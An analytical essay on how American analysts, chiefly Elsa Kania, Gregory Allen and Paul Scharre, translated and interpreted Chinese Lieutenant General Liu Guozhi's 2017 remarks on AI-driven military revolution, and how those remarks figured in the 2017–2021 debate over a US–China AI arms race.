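# How Western analysts have read Liu Guozhi's statements on AI and military revolution

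## What Liu Guozhi said in 2017 and how it was translated

Liu Guozhi (刘国治) is a Chinese physicist and lieutenant general. From 2016 to about 2021 he directed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In March 2017 he predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to "a profound military revolution" and said, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" That October he called the military use of AI an opportunity for the PLA to overtake. Analysts in the United States translated the remarks and for years cited them as evidence of how the Chinese military thinks about AI. A reader can take his words as the outlook of a country in an arms race, as a strategy, or as an aspiration that does not yet have a strategy. The interpretation matters because Americans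 have used the remarks in arguments about competition with China and the dangers of military AI.

Liu's office gives some idea of how much weight to give his words. The commission's task is to drive innovation in science and technology, as Bresnick explains in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It was part of the General Armament Department, the PLA's old equipment organisation, until the military reforms that began in 2015 made it a separate CMC body. So Liu was senior, knew the science, and had the job of promoting new technology. The Academy of Military Science is responsible for writing doctrine, as Elsa Kania notes in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), her report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At least part of the money for military AI came through another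 CMC organ, the Equipment Development Department.

### The March remarks

Liu spoke in March 2017 as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. China Military Online, a PLA news site, carried his remarks on 7 March under a headline that Kania translates as "Artificial Intelligence Will Accelerate the Process of Military Transformation". (One of her endnotes gives the date as 17 March, but the web address in the same note gives 7 March.) The account of these remarks relies on her translation, not the Chinese text.

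He began by saying that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and that rapid advances in AI meant "we" were "entering the era of intelligentization". AI would speed up a military transformation already in progress and fundamentally change the "programming" of units, their styles of operation, their equipment systems, and their "models of combat power generation". These changes would lead to a profound military revolution. "Programming" here most likely refers to the make-up and organisation of PLA units, not to software. "Combat power generation" is a stock PLA expression for the way an army turns people, weapons and training into usable fighting strength.

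Liu then advised, "Facing disruptive technology, [we] must … seize the opportunity to change paradigms", and followed this with the line about disrupting or being disrupted.

Kania's main account quotes only the opening phrases and the closing advice, and summarises the middle of Liu's argument, including its four changes. She also quotes a fragment of it as an epigraph five pages earlier: "Artificial intelligence…will lead to a profound military revolution…". The epigraph omits the chain of changes in organisation and equipment that, in her summary, "ultimately" leads to the revolution. Quoting it alone therefore credits Liu with a blunter claim than the one Kania reports.

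Kania had also published an English version of the slogan in June 2017, in a Strategy Bridge article whose title opens with *数字化* ("digitalization"). In that version, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" comes directly after the forecast of a military revolution, and the sentence about facing disruptive technology and seizing the opportunity is missing. On its own, the slogan can sound like a threat to a rival. Kania restored the missing sentence in November, and with it Liu is clearly telling his own side what it must do. The "we" is Kania's addition, marked by square brackets.

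### Informatized war, intelligentized war and military revolution

Liu's meaning depends largely on three PLA terms. *Informatized* warfare (信息化) is the PLA's name for present-day warfare, which is built on information technology and networks. Bresnick describes it as using information technology to improve command and control, aid precision strikes, and exploit space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. *Intelligentized* warfare (智能化) is the stage that PLA writers expect next, in which, according to Kania, AI will be as integral as information technology has been until now. In Chinese doctrine, both are stages of modernisation that follow *mechanization*, although the phases overlap. The PLA was still mechanizing when Liu urged it to adopt AI. In his speech to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping, the Party leader, asked it to achieve basic mechanization by 2020.

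"Intelligentization" is ugly English, and Kania considered "smart" as an alternative. She kept the longer word partly because the journal *China Military Science* had used it in its own English, and partly because it parallels "informatization". However, the term looks more exact than it is, since the same Chinese characters can describe a "smart" household device, an autonomous drone, or the remaking of a whole economy. Later definitions also vary. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, ties the concept to AI-based weapons systems. RAND (2026) defines it more broadly as the integration of AI into military operations and strategy. Bresnick adds "other advanced technologies" and says the official definitions are deliberately vague. Liu's announcement of an era of intelligentization therefore did not commit the PLA to any particular machine.

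A *military revolution* is a change in technology and organisation so deep that it alters how wars are fought. The term that Kania found in Liu's remarks, 军事革命, is the usual one in PLA writing and can equally well be translated as "revolution in military affairs", or RMA. Western historians often distinguish the two, using "military revolution" for upheavals that happen whether or not states and armies want them, and "RMA" for innovations that armed forces bring about deliberately. The translation therefore affects whether Liu seems to be describing a change beyond the PLA's control or one it could set out to make. In the notes to her article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania says that the distinction matters less to the PLA, which is probably right. If so, the English phrase can't support an argument about Chinese intentions. The headline over Liu's remarks used a milder term, 军事变革, "military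 transformation".

Liu was using vocabulary that others had already introduced. Kania's notes list a January 2016 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, in which Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defense University announced the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. Pang had been writing on the subject since the early 2000s. In March 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published a piece on AI "disruptively" changing the rules of the game. Xi had spoken of a global military revolution in 2014. Liu's remarks are therefore less useful as a clue to his personal thinking, but more useful as a sign that ideas from the PLA's academics had reached a lieutenant general with a national post who was willing to repeat them in public.

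### The October remarks and overtaking on a bend

CCTV News, the news service of China's state broadcaster, published the second set of remarks on 22 October 2017. Four days earlier, in his speech opening the Party Congress, Xi had told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, so Liu was expanding on Xi's instruction. The Chinese headline, 刘国治中将:军事智能化发展是我军弯道超车的战略机遇, translates almost literally as "Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi: the development of military intelligentization is our military's strategic opportunity to overtake on a bend." Bresnick quotes Liu as calling it a "rare opportunity".

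The difficult part is the phrase 弯道超车 (*wandao chaoche*), which Liu had also used in March. It is a driving term that combines 弯道, a bend in the road, with 超车, to overtake. The faster car stays in front on a straight, but it has to slow down on a bend, where a driver who takes the inside line well can pass it. Anyone who applies the phrase to himself admits that he is behind and claims that coming conditions offer a chance to overtake that earlier ones did not.

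Kania translated the phrase in the March remarks as "change paradigms" and gave the literal meaning in a footnote. Her choice makes sense of the metaphor, since the bend stands for a moment when the technology of war changes. It also suited her report's argument that the PLA hoped to gain an advantage by changing the terms of military competition. But a reader who skips the footnote will think Liu was urging his colleagues to think differently about war, and will not learn that he was talking about overtaking someone.

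By 2021 she had moved to "turn sharply to surpass", and she invited suggestions for something better. This version restores the rivalry and the sense of speed. But in the Chinese, the bend is in the road, so every driver meets it and the skill lies in using it. "Turn sharply" makes it a manoeuvre by the driver, which hints at a sudden, chosen change of course, perhaps to catch an opponent off guard, that the four characters do not require.

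In his main text, Bresnick translates Liu's phrase as "overtake [competitors] on the curve". This is the closest of the English versions to the Chinese, and the brackets show that the original has no object. His endnotes are less consistent. He translates the October headline as "Turn Sharply to Surpass" in one and the same headline, from the same broadcaster, as "Overtake Other Countries" in another. The second version omits the curve and adds the other countries. Someone who saw only that version might well conclude that Liu had announced a bid for supremacy, when the headline refers to an opportunity.

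Liu's reference to overtaking implies a rival ahead, and Kania reports that the PLA measures itself against the US military, which its writers call the "powerful adversary" (强敌). Filling in "the United States" is therefore a fair inference about whom Liu had in mind. It doesn't show what China would do once in front, or whether Liu thought it would get there.

Liu was again borrowing, this time combining two stock phrases that a Chinese officer would have recognised. On 30 June 2016, more than eight months before Liu used 弯道超车 at the National People's Congress, *PLA Daily* ran a headline on how to achieve it in defence science and technology. Kania translates the headline as "How To Achieve Paradigm Changes", which also omits the metaphor of a car overtaking on a bend. "Strategic opportunity" was just as familiar by October 2017. In July, the State Council, China's cabinet, had published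 a national AI plan that referred to a "major strategic opportunity" in the same field.

### Forecast, exhortation and plan

Liu's remarks include different kinds of statement, which need to be tested in different ways. Most of what he said in March was a forecast that a technological revolution was near, that AI would change how armies organise, equip themselves and fight, and that a military revolution would follow. In the passages that Kania translates, he gave no dates and named no weapon or threshold by which an observer could tell that the revolution had come. Such a forecast shows what a senior official expected, or thought it useful to say he expected, but even a sincere forecast can be wrong. It was also about war in general, so it would apply to the American military as much as to the Chinese.

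Liu's most widely repeated lines, "Must seize the opportunity" and "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!", are exhortations to his own side that appeal to the fear of being left behind. Kania describes that fear as widespread in the PLA, which had failed to keep pace during the earlier revolution in information technology and dreaded another "generational gap" with the United States. The lines are decent evidence of anxiety but weak evidence of policy, because officials urge people to do things that the organisation is not yet doing. Liu also had an ordinary bureaucratic reason to press the point, since a military convinced that disruption was coming would take more interest in a commission for science and technology. The October headline is partly description and partly exhortation, because telling one's own organisation that something is an opportunity is a way of urging people to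 take it.

Liu's remarks contain very little of a plan. The closest they come is in a note to Kania's article for The Strategy Bridge, where she cites the March remarks, along with a newspaper piece by another author, as evidence that the PLA wants to share in civilian advances through "military-civil integration", the national policy of pooling commercial and defence technology. This is a general direction that Xi had already set, with a commission under his own leadership to oversee it. The State Council document of July 2017, by contrast, has a deadline (China is to lead the world in AI by 2030), a target for the size of the industry (1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion), and a short list of military uses: support for command decisions, defence equipment, and "military deduction", which covers war-gaming and simulation. Researchers at CSET think Western studies are right to concentrate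 on leaders' statements and official plans, but they call high-level plans "poor indicators" of how AI develops in practice, and warn that sceptics may dismiss public statements from Beijing as "cheap talk".

Liu's remarks were exhortations, from which Kania inferred the PLA's intentions. In June 2017, in The Strategy Bridge, Kania introduced them with the statement that the PLA "recognizes and seeks to capitalize on" the shift to intelligentized warfare. In the November report, the PLA only "appears to recognize and intend to capitalize" on it, though the quotations from Liu are almost the same. In a footnote to the report, Kania adds that the PLA did not seem to have a formal, official strategy for AI, and that its technical and command officers probably held different views. Seven years later, Bresnick wrote that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized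 warfare.

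## 2017: Elsa Kania's "Battlefield Singularity"

Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* on 28 November 2017, almost nine months after Liu's March remarks. She was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and had written her undergraduate thesis on PLA thinking about information warfare. For the report she read publicly available Chinese-language news stories, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, technical papers and patents. She also spoke to PLA academics and visited the Military Museum in Beijing, where one exhibit showed a swarm of drones attacking an aircraft carrier.

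Open sources are good evidence of what PLA writers were telling one another but, as Kania acknowledges, much weaker evidence of what Chinese weapons could do. She often could not judge how sophisticated a reported system was, and some research would never appear in public. Chinese publishers also aimed some of the material at foreigners. When a missile designer told *China Daily* that future cruise missiles would have "a very high level" of AI, Kania remarked in an endnote that a story in English was intended for a Western audience.

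Kania argues that the PLA expects AI to change the character of war and wants to use that change to overtake the United States, "rather than just catch up with or match" it. Since the 1990s the PLA had competed as the weaker side, building "trump card" weapons (杀手锏) aimed at weak points in American networks. She thinks that with AI it may instead try to lead through "leapfrog development", skipping a stage in which it is behind. State funding, a large pool of students, plentiful data and close ties between companies and the military could help it do so.

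The report is less clear about how far behind China was. Kania cites LinkedIn figures for early 2017 that show 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. In her conclusion, she writes that the United States "remains ahead" but also that China is "no longer in a position of technological inferiority". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the gap was small. In the executive summary, she writes that China "sees itself as close to catching up with and overtaking" the United States, but the endnote cites another of her own articles rather than a Chinese source.

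### Where Liu appears

The chapter on China's rise in AI opens with a shortened version of Liu's forecast of "a profound military revolution" as its epigraph. The next few pages mostly cover civilian work, including Chinese teams' wins in image-recognition contests, patent applications, and a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. Kania had a reason for this order, since the PLA hoped to borrow from such work. But the epigraph presents commercial progress as militarily significant before she has shown how it would lead to military progress, and she later warns that some algorithms would be hard to transfer.

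Liu returns in the passage on the PLA's strategic thinking. Kania writes that "at the highest levels" the PLA appears to recognize the shift to intelligentized warfare and to intend to profit from it. The rest of the paragraph supports this claim as follows:

1. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 includes military uses.
2. Liu announces the era of intelligentization, forecasts a military revolution and warns his own side to disrupt or be disrupted.
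3. Kania adds her own judgement that the PLA "may have a unique opportunity", because Chinese AI is advancing quickly.
4. "Under these conditions", she writes, the PLA "intends" to get ahead of its military rivals and to take "the initiative in future warfare".

The phrase about taking the initiative comes from a June 2017 article by He Lei, vice president of the Academy of Military Science, in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. Kania names him only in an endnote, so a reader who has just read Liu's warning may well attribute the phrase to Liu. Her paragraph also drops a hedge between its start, where the PLA "appears" to intend something, and its end, where it "intends" it. He Lei is arguably the better source, because his academy writes doctrine and Liu's commission does not. Even so, Kania moves from two officers' opinions to a claim about the whole military's purpose.

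An earlier version of the paragraph, published in The Strategy Bridge in June, had even less support. It mentioned neither He Lei nor the State Council plan, which had not yet come out, and Liu was its only source for what the PLA recognized "at the highest levels". A critic who accused Kania of inferring the PLA's views from one general would have a fair case against the June article but a much weaker one against the November report.

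Kania names Liu twice more, citing the same news article from March, and these statements are calmer. In one, he expected a hybrid of human and machine intelligence to be the highest form of intelligence in future. Kania gives this as a reason to doubt that the PLA would soon adopt fully autonomous systems. In the other, he gave the military and industry advice on coordination, telling them to avoid duplicating work and to agree on common standards.

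### The evidence behind "the PLA intends"

Liu's remarks could show what the PLA intended only if he spoke for more than himself and the PLA was prepared to spend money on his forecast. Kania relies mainly on other evidence for both points.

The best sign that senior staff shared his outlook is an article that the CMC's Joint Staff Department published under its own name in August 2016, more than six months before Liu spoke. Writing in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, the department called on the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. The article cited AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that spring. PLA institutions held seminars on the match, and *China Military Science* published a summary of one with participants from the Academy of Military Science and two military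 universities. Although the seminars are good evidence of interest, they do little to show that such a program could help run a war, since Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board. PLA authors whom Kania cites similarly noted that data about one's own forces is hard to collect and data about an enemy's is harder.

Xi Jinping had far more authority than Liu, but the military speeches of his that Kania quotes are about innovation in general. In 2014 he urged the PLA to "vigorously advance military innovation" and to close the gap with its rivals. His October 2017 speech, which included an instruction to speed up intelligentization, would have supported the phrase "at the highest levels" better than Liu's remarks do. Kania cites that speech only for the aim of making China a "science and technology superpower".

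The State Council's plan committed the whole government, though defence was a small part of it. Kania reports that Liu's commission was among the bodies responsible for carrying out the plan. So by November 2017 he headed an office with a formal role in national AI policy, which gives his words more weight in retrospect than they had in March.

Funded projects are the firmest evidence because they show what the PLA was doing. It was paying for research on automatic target recognition, decision aids for fighter aircraft and the control of drone swarms. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones as a swarm in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. At the National University of Defense Technology, a team under Liu Zhong (not Liu Guozhi) had worked since 2006 on software to help commanders plan, and by December 2015 some units had received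 a version, at least for trials. The PLA had started on some of this work long before Liu Guozhi promoted it in public. Kania could not produce a credible estimate of total funding, and for several projects she gives no sources in her endnotes, only a note that they are available on request.

### What Kania argued before Liu spoke

On 23 February 2017, twelve days before Liu's remarks appeared, Kania testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The hearing's programme, in the commission's *China's Advanced Weapons*, lists her on a panel about "Counterspace, Unmanned, and Artificial Intelligence Weapons Programs". In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Kania (2017) told the commission that the PLA expected AI to "fundamentally alter the character of warfare"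 and to turn informatized war into intelligentized war. The November report repeats the sentence almost word for word but changes "will" to "could".

Much of the later evidence was already in the testimony, including the Joint Staff Department's article, the AlphaGo seminars and the writings of Pang Hongliang and Chen Hanghui. The phrase "at the highest levels" was there too, describing the PLA's interest in AI for command systems. Liu himself did not appear, though a footnote mentioned his commission as a body that others had compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Two days before the hearing, in The National Interest's *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, Kania had also written that the PLA "recognizes the disruptive potential" of military AI, so she did not need Liu's slogan to reach that view.

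The quotation therefore illustrates Kania's thesis, but most of her case would still hold if someone proved that Liu was only lobbying for his commission. The Joint Staff Department had written about AI's effect on command, whereas Liu, the head of a CMC organ, was now publicly predicting that AI would change warfare as a whole. His wording was also more memorable than a workshop summary usually is.

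Kania's other sources are less independent than their number suggests. They are mostly officers, academics and officials who write in a controlled press and share a stock of phrases. Many were also responding to the Third Offset, the Pentagon's programme to regain a technological lead through AI, robotics and related technologies. Kania says that close study of such American initiatives had influenced the PLA's early thinking. The sources' agreement is therefore good evidence of which ideas were in fashion, but it adds little evidence that the forecast was right.

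Kania often writes "the PLA intends", but she also warns that PLA views might not be unified and that the PLA seemed to have no formal strategy for AI. She reports that the PLA academics she spoke to knew the idea of intelligentization but had no "coherent, consensus set of ideas or theories" about AI in war. She sees "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in PLA writing and contrasts this with a September 2017 article that called for "cool thinking" about AI. She also thinks the services might use intelligentization to compete for resources. Most of these cautions are in footnotes or deep in the text. The executive summary often uses "could" and "may", but it does not mention that the PLA seemed to lack a formal strategy and an agreed theory.

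### The battlefield singularity

Kania's title uses "singularity" to mean the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. This is narrower than the meaning in most writing about AI, where the word refers to a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control or understanding. Kania attributes the idea of a battlefield singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", although her notes on it cite only one article, by Chen Hanghui, from March 2016.

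The argument starts from the advantage of acting first. If AI lets one side observe, decide and strike faster, the other must speed up too, until a commander who approves each action only slows down his own forces. He then moves from "in the loop", where he takes part in every decision, to "on the loop", where he keeps final authority but lets machines handle individual decisions. Machines become the main fighters, and people plan, administer and command.

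None of this comes from Liu, whose remark about hybrid intelligence suggests keeping people involved. So the report takes its title and its epigraph on military revolution from two officers who were making different points, and a reader could easily mistake them for one argument.

Kania became more doubtful during 2017 that the PLA would remove people from decisions. PLA commanders tend to centralize authority and mistrust subordinates. In June, she wrote in The Strategy Bridge that this might make AI attractive to them as a way to rely less on their own personnel. By November she had added the opposite possibility, that officers reluctant to delegate to a subordinate might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine. She concluded that full autonomy was unlikely soon, though the PLA might be less averse to it than the Americans. She also doubted that the American promise to keep humans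 in the loop was secure, and asked whether the person who approves a target is really informed if software has already selected and interpreted the intelligence.

### Recommendations and preface

In February Kania had recommended that Congress take five measures to compete with China: support monitoring of the PLA's progress, sustain research funding, guard against technology theft, develop defences against Chinese drones and protect American drones from jamming.

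Kania's November list of recommendations is longer. She wanted the Pentagon to study PLA thinking and run war games between forces with different command cultures. She also wanted the government to screen Chinese investment more closely, perhaps restrict exports of specialized AI chips, attract foreign talent and fund basic research. She objected to a proposed 10 per cent cut in the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems. She did not expect controls to achieve much by themselves, because companies do most of the leading research and knowledge spreads easily across borders. She thought China could innovate even under a perfect embargo.

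She also added proposals for preventing "uncontrollable escalation", which were not in the testimony. She recommended that the Pentagon set up a working group on accidents and crisis stability, test AI systems thoroughly before fielding them, look into "circuit breakers" that could stop them, and consider supporting unofficial or semi-official talks with China.

Kania makes these proposals because she is concerned that military competition in AI "could result in destabilizing arms race dynamics". Each side fears that the other will decide faster, so it has a motive to automate its weapons and command systems. Algorithms trained on different data may then interact in ways neither side foresaw, and a crisis may escalate before anyone can intervene, even if neither government wants a war. Kania does not explain how the United States could pursue an advantage without adding to the pressure to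 automate. She thinks great powers are unlikely to accept limits on weapons they consider critical, so she looks for dangers they would all want to avoid.

Paul Scharre, who directed the CNAS programme on technology and national security, wrote a preface with a different emphasis. He describes AI as "a key area of strategic competition", quotes Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and recommends the report to professionals "concerned about maintaining U.S. strategic advantage". He does not mention escalation or talks with China. He says that Kania explores "China's strategy" for military AI, although she writes in a footnote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal one.

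A preface has to persuade busy people to read on, and Kania also wanted the United States to compete, so the preface and her report were hardly opposed. Their difference matters more because CNAS's web page for the report carries the preface and executive summary, with the full text in a separate document. Anyone who stopped at that page would have read Putin's remark, the phrase "China's strategy" and one sentence about arms-race dynamics, but not Liu's words or the footnote about the missing strategy.

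## 2018 to 2021: the argument over an AI arms race

In 2017 Kania warned that competition in military AI could turn into a destabilizing arms race. For the next four years, analysts in Washington argued over whether such a race had begun, whether "arms race" was the right term, and what Chinese officials thought about it. Liu's remarks matter less to this argument than one might expect. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published in February 2019, never names him, but Allen concludes, much as Kania did, that China's leaders expect AI to change warfare and hope to use it to gain an advantage over the United States.

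Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank scholars and company executives. Unlike a reader of China Military Online, he could ask them questions. But he kept some of them anonymous, and they knew they were talking to an American, whereas Liu had spoken in Chinese at a domestic political meeting.

Allen's evidence also overlaps with Kania's. Allen thanks her for her comments and translations, cites her on the meaning of "intelligentized", and uses the same 2016 article by the CMC's Joint Staff Department. His new material comes from his meetings and the speeches he heard in 2018.

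### What Allen heard in China

Three of Allen's sixteen judgments bear directly on Liu. Allen wrote that Chinese officials had begun to express concern about an AI arms race, but that most of China's leaders thought greater military use of AI was inevitable and were pursuing it "aggressively". He also wrote that the government saw AI as a chance for leapfrog development.

Diplomats and scholars voiced most of the concern. Fu Ying, vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, told a Beijing conference in July 2018 that countries should "cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". One official privately told Allen that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks fewer casualties may be more willing to attack. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for military robots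 and cyber systems, but recognised that they would be hard to achieve because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor.

In October, Allen heard Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the CMC's General Office, speak at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Ding said that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" by exploiting an ongoing "military revolution". He is the closest parallel to Liu in Allen's report, since both men held posts under the CMC and connected AI with a military revolution. But Ding spoke of narrowing a gap, whereas Liu had spoken of overtaking. Ding may have chosen the more modest goal because foreigners were listening, or the two generals may have had different expectations. It isn't clear from their speeches alone which goal the CMC had adopted.

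Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state-owned arms maker NORINCO, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that there would be "no people fighting" on future battlefields. He also said AI might replace a command structure dominated by humans. His forecast is easier to test than Liu's because it gives a date, but his company had a commercial interest in promoting such weapons. He also seems to have disagreed with Liu, who had expected a combination of human and machine intelligence to be the highest form of intelligence. Quoting either man as the voice of "China" therefore leaves out the other's view.

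### Whether officials can fear a race and still join it

Allen thinks it is hasty to conclude from Fu Ying's appeal for cooperation and Zeng's enthusiasm for robot armies that China's diplomats were falsely reassuring foreigners while its arms industry carried on developing weapons. He argues that states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, so China's military programmes do not by themselves prove that its officials were lying about their fears.

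Allen does not spell out the reasoning, but it is familiar from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened. Two governments may both prefer fewer autonomous weapons, but if neither can check what the other is building, each fears being the only one to hold back, so both build them.

Liu's "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" expresses a fear of holding back. The slogan gives a reason to compete but doesn't show whether Liu welcomed the competition, so he may or may not have shared Fu Ying's worries. None of his quoted remarks from 2017 mentions escalation, accidents or arms control.

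Allen's best evidence against Chinese sincerity comes from the United Nations. In April 2018 China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but its position paper defined them so narrowly that Allen considered the ban "unnecessary and useless". Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, lists the five characteristics in the definition:

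- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A drone that finds and attacks a target by itself would fall outside this definition if an operator could still call it off. Kania points out that no military appears to want a weapon that nobody can stop. China could therefore support the ban without giving up anything it was likely to build. Chinese companies were meanwhile selling drones with some autonomy. One of them, Ziyan, had sold its Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter, to the United Arab Emirates and advertised that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". The advertisement is weak evidence of what the helicopter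 could do, but it shows what Ziyan thought buyers wanted.

The position paper is better evidence than a conference speech, because it set out the government's position in a negotiation. Still, it mainly shows that China did not want a treaty to restrict its weapons. Kania says the other major militaries were also unwilling to accept serious constraints. A government that feared accidents and escalation might still choose a narrow definition if it expected its rivals to keep their own weapons. Allen's further reason for doubt is that Chinese researchers seemed less concerned than Western ones. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Allen admits that the evidence on this point is limited.

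### Why China might expect to overtake

In the passages that American analysts quote, Liu describes AI as a bend on which the PLA can overtake the United States, but he doesn't explain why the United States would lose its lead. Allen gives a reason in his account of leapfrog development. The United States has spent heavily on aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision munitions, and companies, politicians and parts of the armed forces have an interest in keeping them. A Chinese think-tank scholar told Allen that the Americans would therefore spend too much on maintaining and upgrading mature systems and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete.

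China also has interests that protect old equipment, but Allen thinks they are much weaker. Its military budget tripled between 2007 and 2017, and many of its existing weapons were widely seen as needing replacement. His example is cheap, long-range autonomous submarines, which China was developing to threaten American carrier groups without building an equal fleet.

The theory is plausible, but Allen presents it conditionally ("If China is correct"), and his report contains good reasons to doubt it. A Tsinghua University study counted 977 top AI specialists in China and 5,518 in the United States. In November 2018, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that American companies led in chips, operating systems and open-source algorithms. China also depended on foreign chips, so Washington could obstruct an attempt to overtake the United States. American export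 restrictions had recently brought the Chinese electronics company ZTE close to bankruptcy.

Researchers at CSET proposed supplementing the usual study of leaders' speeches and official plans with writings by PLA officers and people in the defence industry. These writings are a useful check on Liu, because he was urging the PLA to seize an opportunity, while specialists have more reason to discuss obstacles. These specialists may still exaggerate a problem to win money for solving it.

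Some American analysts remained eager to compete with China despite doubts about its progress. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Ben Noon and a co-author write that China believes it is "racing" towards military dominance through AI. They cannot tell whether it is near a real revolution in military affairs or "merely stumbling along" behind earlier American ideas. They say that understanding the PLA's efforts could "galvanize" the American military "regardless of China's actual progress". On that view, Liu's forecast could be useful in Washington even if it was wrong.

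### What is wrong with "arms race"

After the White House launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019, Kania completed an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, on whether the United States and China are in an "AI arms race". She calls the notion "inadequate and incomplete as a concept at best". In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other, but AI has many uses, from translation to logistics, and much of the progress comes from companies that sell to civilians. Both militaries were investing more in AI, but Kania thinks their rivalry in it cannot be separated from the wider rivalry between great powers.

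She still considers the competition dangerous, and the security dilemma is central to her explanation. A navy can count its rival's battleships, but outsiders have much more trouble telling whether new software has made an existing missile more accurate or a drone more autonomous. China Electronics Technology Group, for instance, flew a swarm of 200 fixed-wing drones in May 2018, but Kania warns that a swarm's size is a poor measure of its autonomy. Governments that cannot measure a rival's progress may overestimate it and spend more in response, prompting the rival to spend more too.

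Kania also writes that the Third Offset had intensified the PLA's own search for new technology, and that the first steps towards an American AI strategy in 2016 appear to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind. If she is right, Liu's 2017 call to seize the opportunity was partly a reaction to the United States. American analysts then quoted him as a reason to take Chinese competition seriously. His words would therefore be weak evidence that China started the contest, though both sides may still have had grounds for their fears.

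Liu appears once in the main text of the essay, where Kania quotes him as calling military intelligentization "a rare strategic opportunity for our nation to achieve innovation leapfrogging". Her source is a December 2017 article on the *People's Daily* website, which may record a separate remark or another version of the one in the October report. The English wording has "our nation" where the October headline has "our military", and "leapfrogging" instead of the image of overtaking on a bend, so it is less obvious that Liu has a competitor in mind.

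Kania immediately adds that many of the technologies were immature and that it was "too soon to evaluate with confidence" whether the PLA would achieve "these aspirations". In 2017 she had followed Liu's warning with a statement about what the PLA "intends". "Aspirations" describes what he had said better, and she now treats whether China could succeed as a separate question.

Scharre also criticised the term. His 2017 preface to *Battlefield Singularity* had emphasised strategic competition, but in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021 he argued that there was no AI arms race. He still considered military competition in AI risky, partly because countries that believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. Critics of the phrase could therefore agree with Allen's Chinese officials about much of the danger. They objected that talk of a race might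 itself lead governments to hurry.

### Kania's later view of the PLA

In her April 2020 Brookings paper, Kania paid closer attention to what could go wrong if the PLA hurried. She feared that, in trying to catch up with and surpass the United States, it might deploy weapons that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" in real operations. The PLA had no recent experience of war, so it might expect too much of new technology. Kania also thought Chinese assessments tended to exaggerate American capabilities. The PLA had published no policy on how it tested autonomous systems.

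These points give reasons to expect accidents but do not document any. Kania also found the PLA "relatively pragmatic" about the safety and reliability of new technology, and a few Chinese experts and military scientists had begun to write about the risks. In September 2019 the Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal issues raised by military AI. Kania thought the debate about meaningful human control was less established in China than in the United States.

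In 2017 she had suggested that the PLA might be less averse than the Americans to taking people out of decisions, but she now saw "no clear evidence" that it was more inclined to do so than other militaries. She expected it to keep people involved in the near term, mostly for technical reasons, though it might stop doing so if human involvement became a handicap in combat. She was nearly certain that Xi Jinping would remain in the loop on nuclear weapons.

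Kania still held to her main argument, that the PLA wanted to use AI to surpass the United States, but she now supported it with better evidence. In the main text of the Brookings paper, she quotes Xi rather than Liu on "turning sharply to surpass". Her source is a Xinhua article published on 15 September 2017, five weeks before the report of Liu's October remarks. Liu's slogan about overtaking therefore already had Xi's authority, which makes it stronger evidence of official ambition but weaker evidence that Liu had any special insight.

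Kania said the CMC had not yet released a policy or strategy that formally set out its plans for military AI. She also had no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon", which had been in its official dictionary since 2011. But she warned that PLA capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources could reveal.

Her advice also changed. She still wanted the United States to invest in defence innovation, watch China closely and train more linguists. But she now also urged the Pentagon to be careful about how it announced new capabilities, because she thought publicity for the Third Offset might have led China to redouble its efforts. She recommended shared standards for testing AI systems and talks between the two militaries, having already proposed unofficial talks in 2017.

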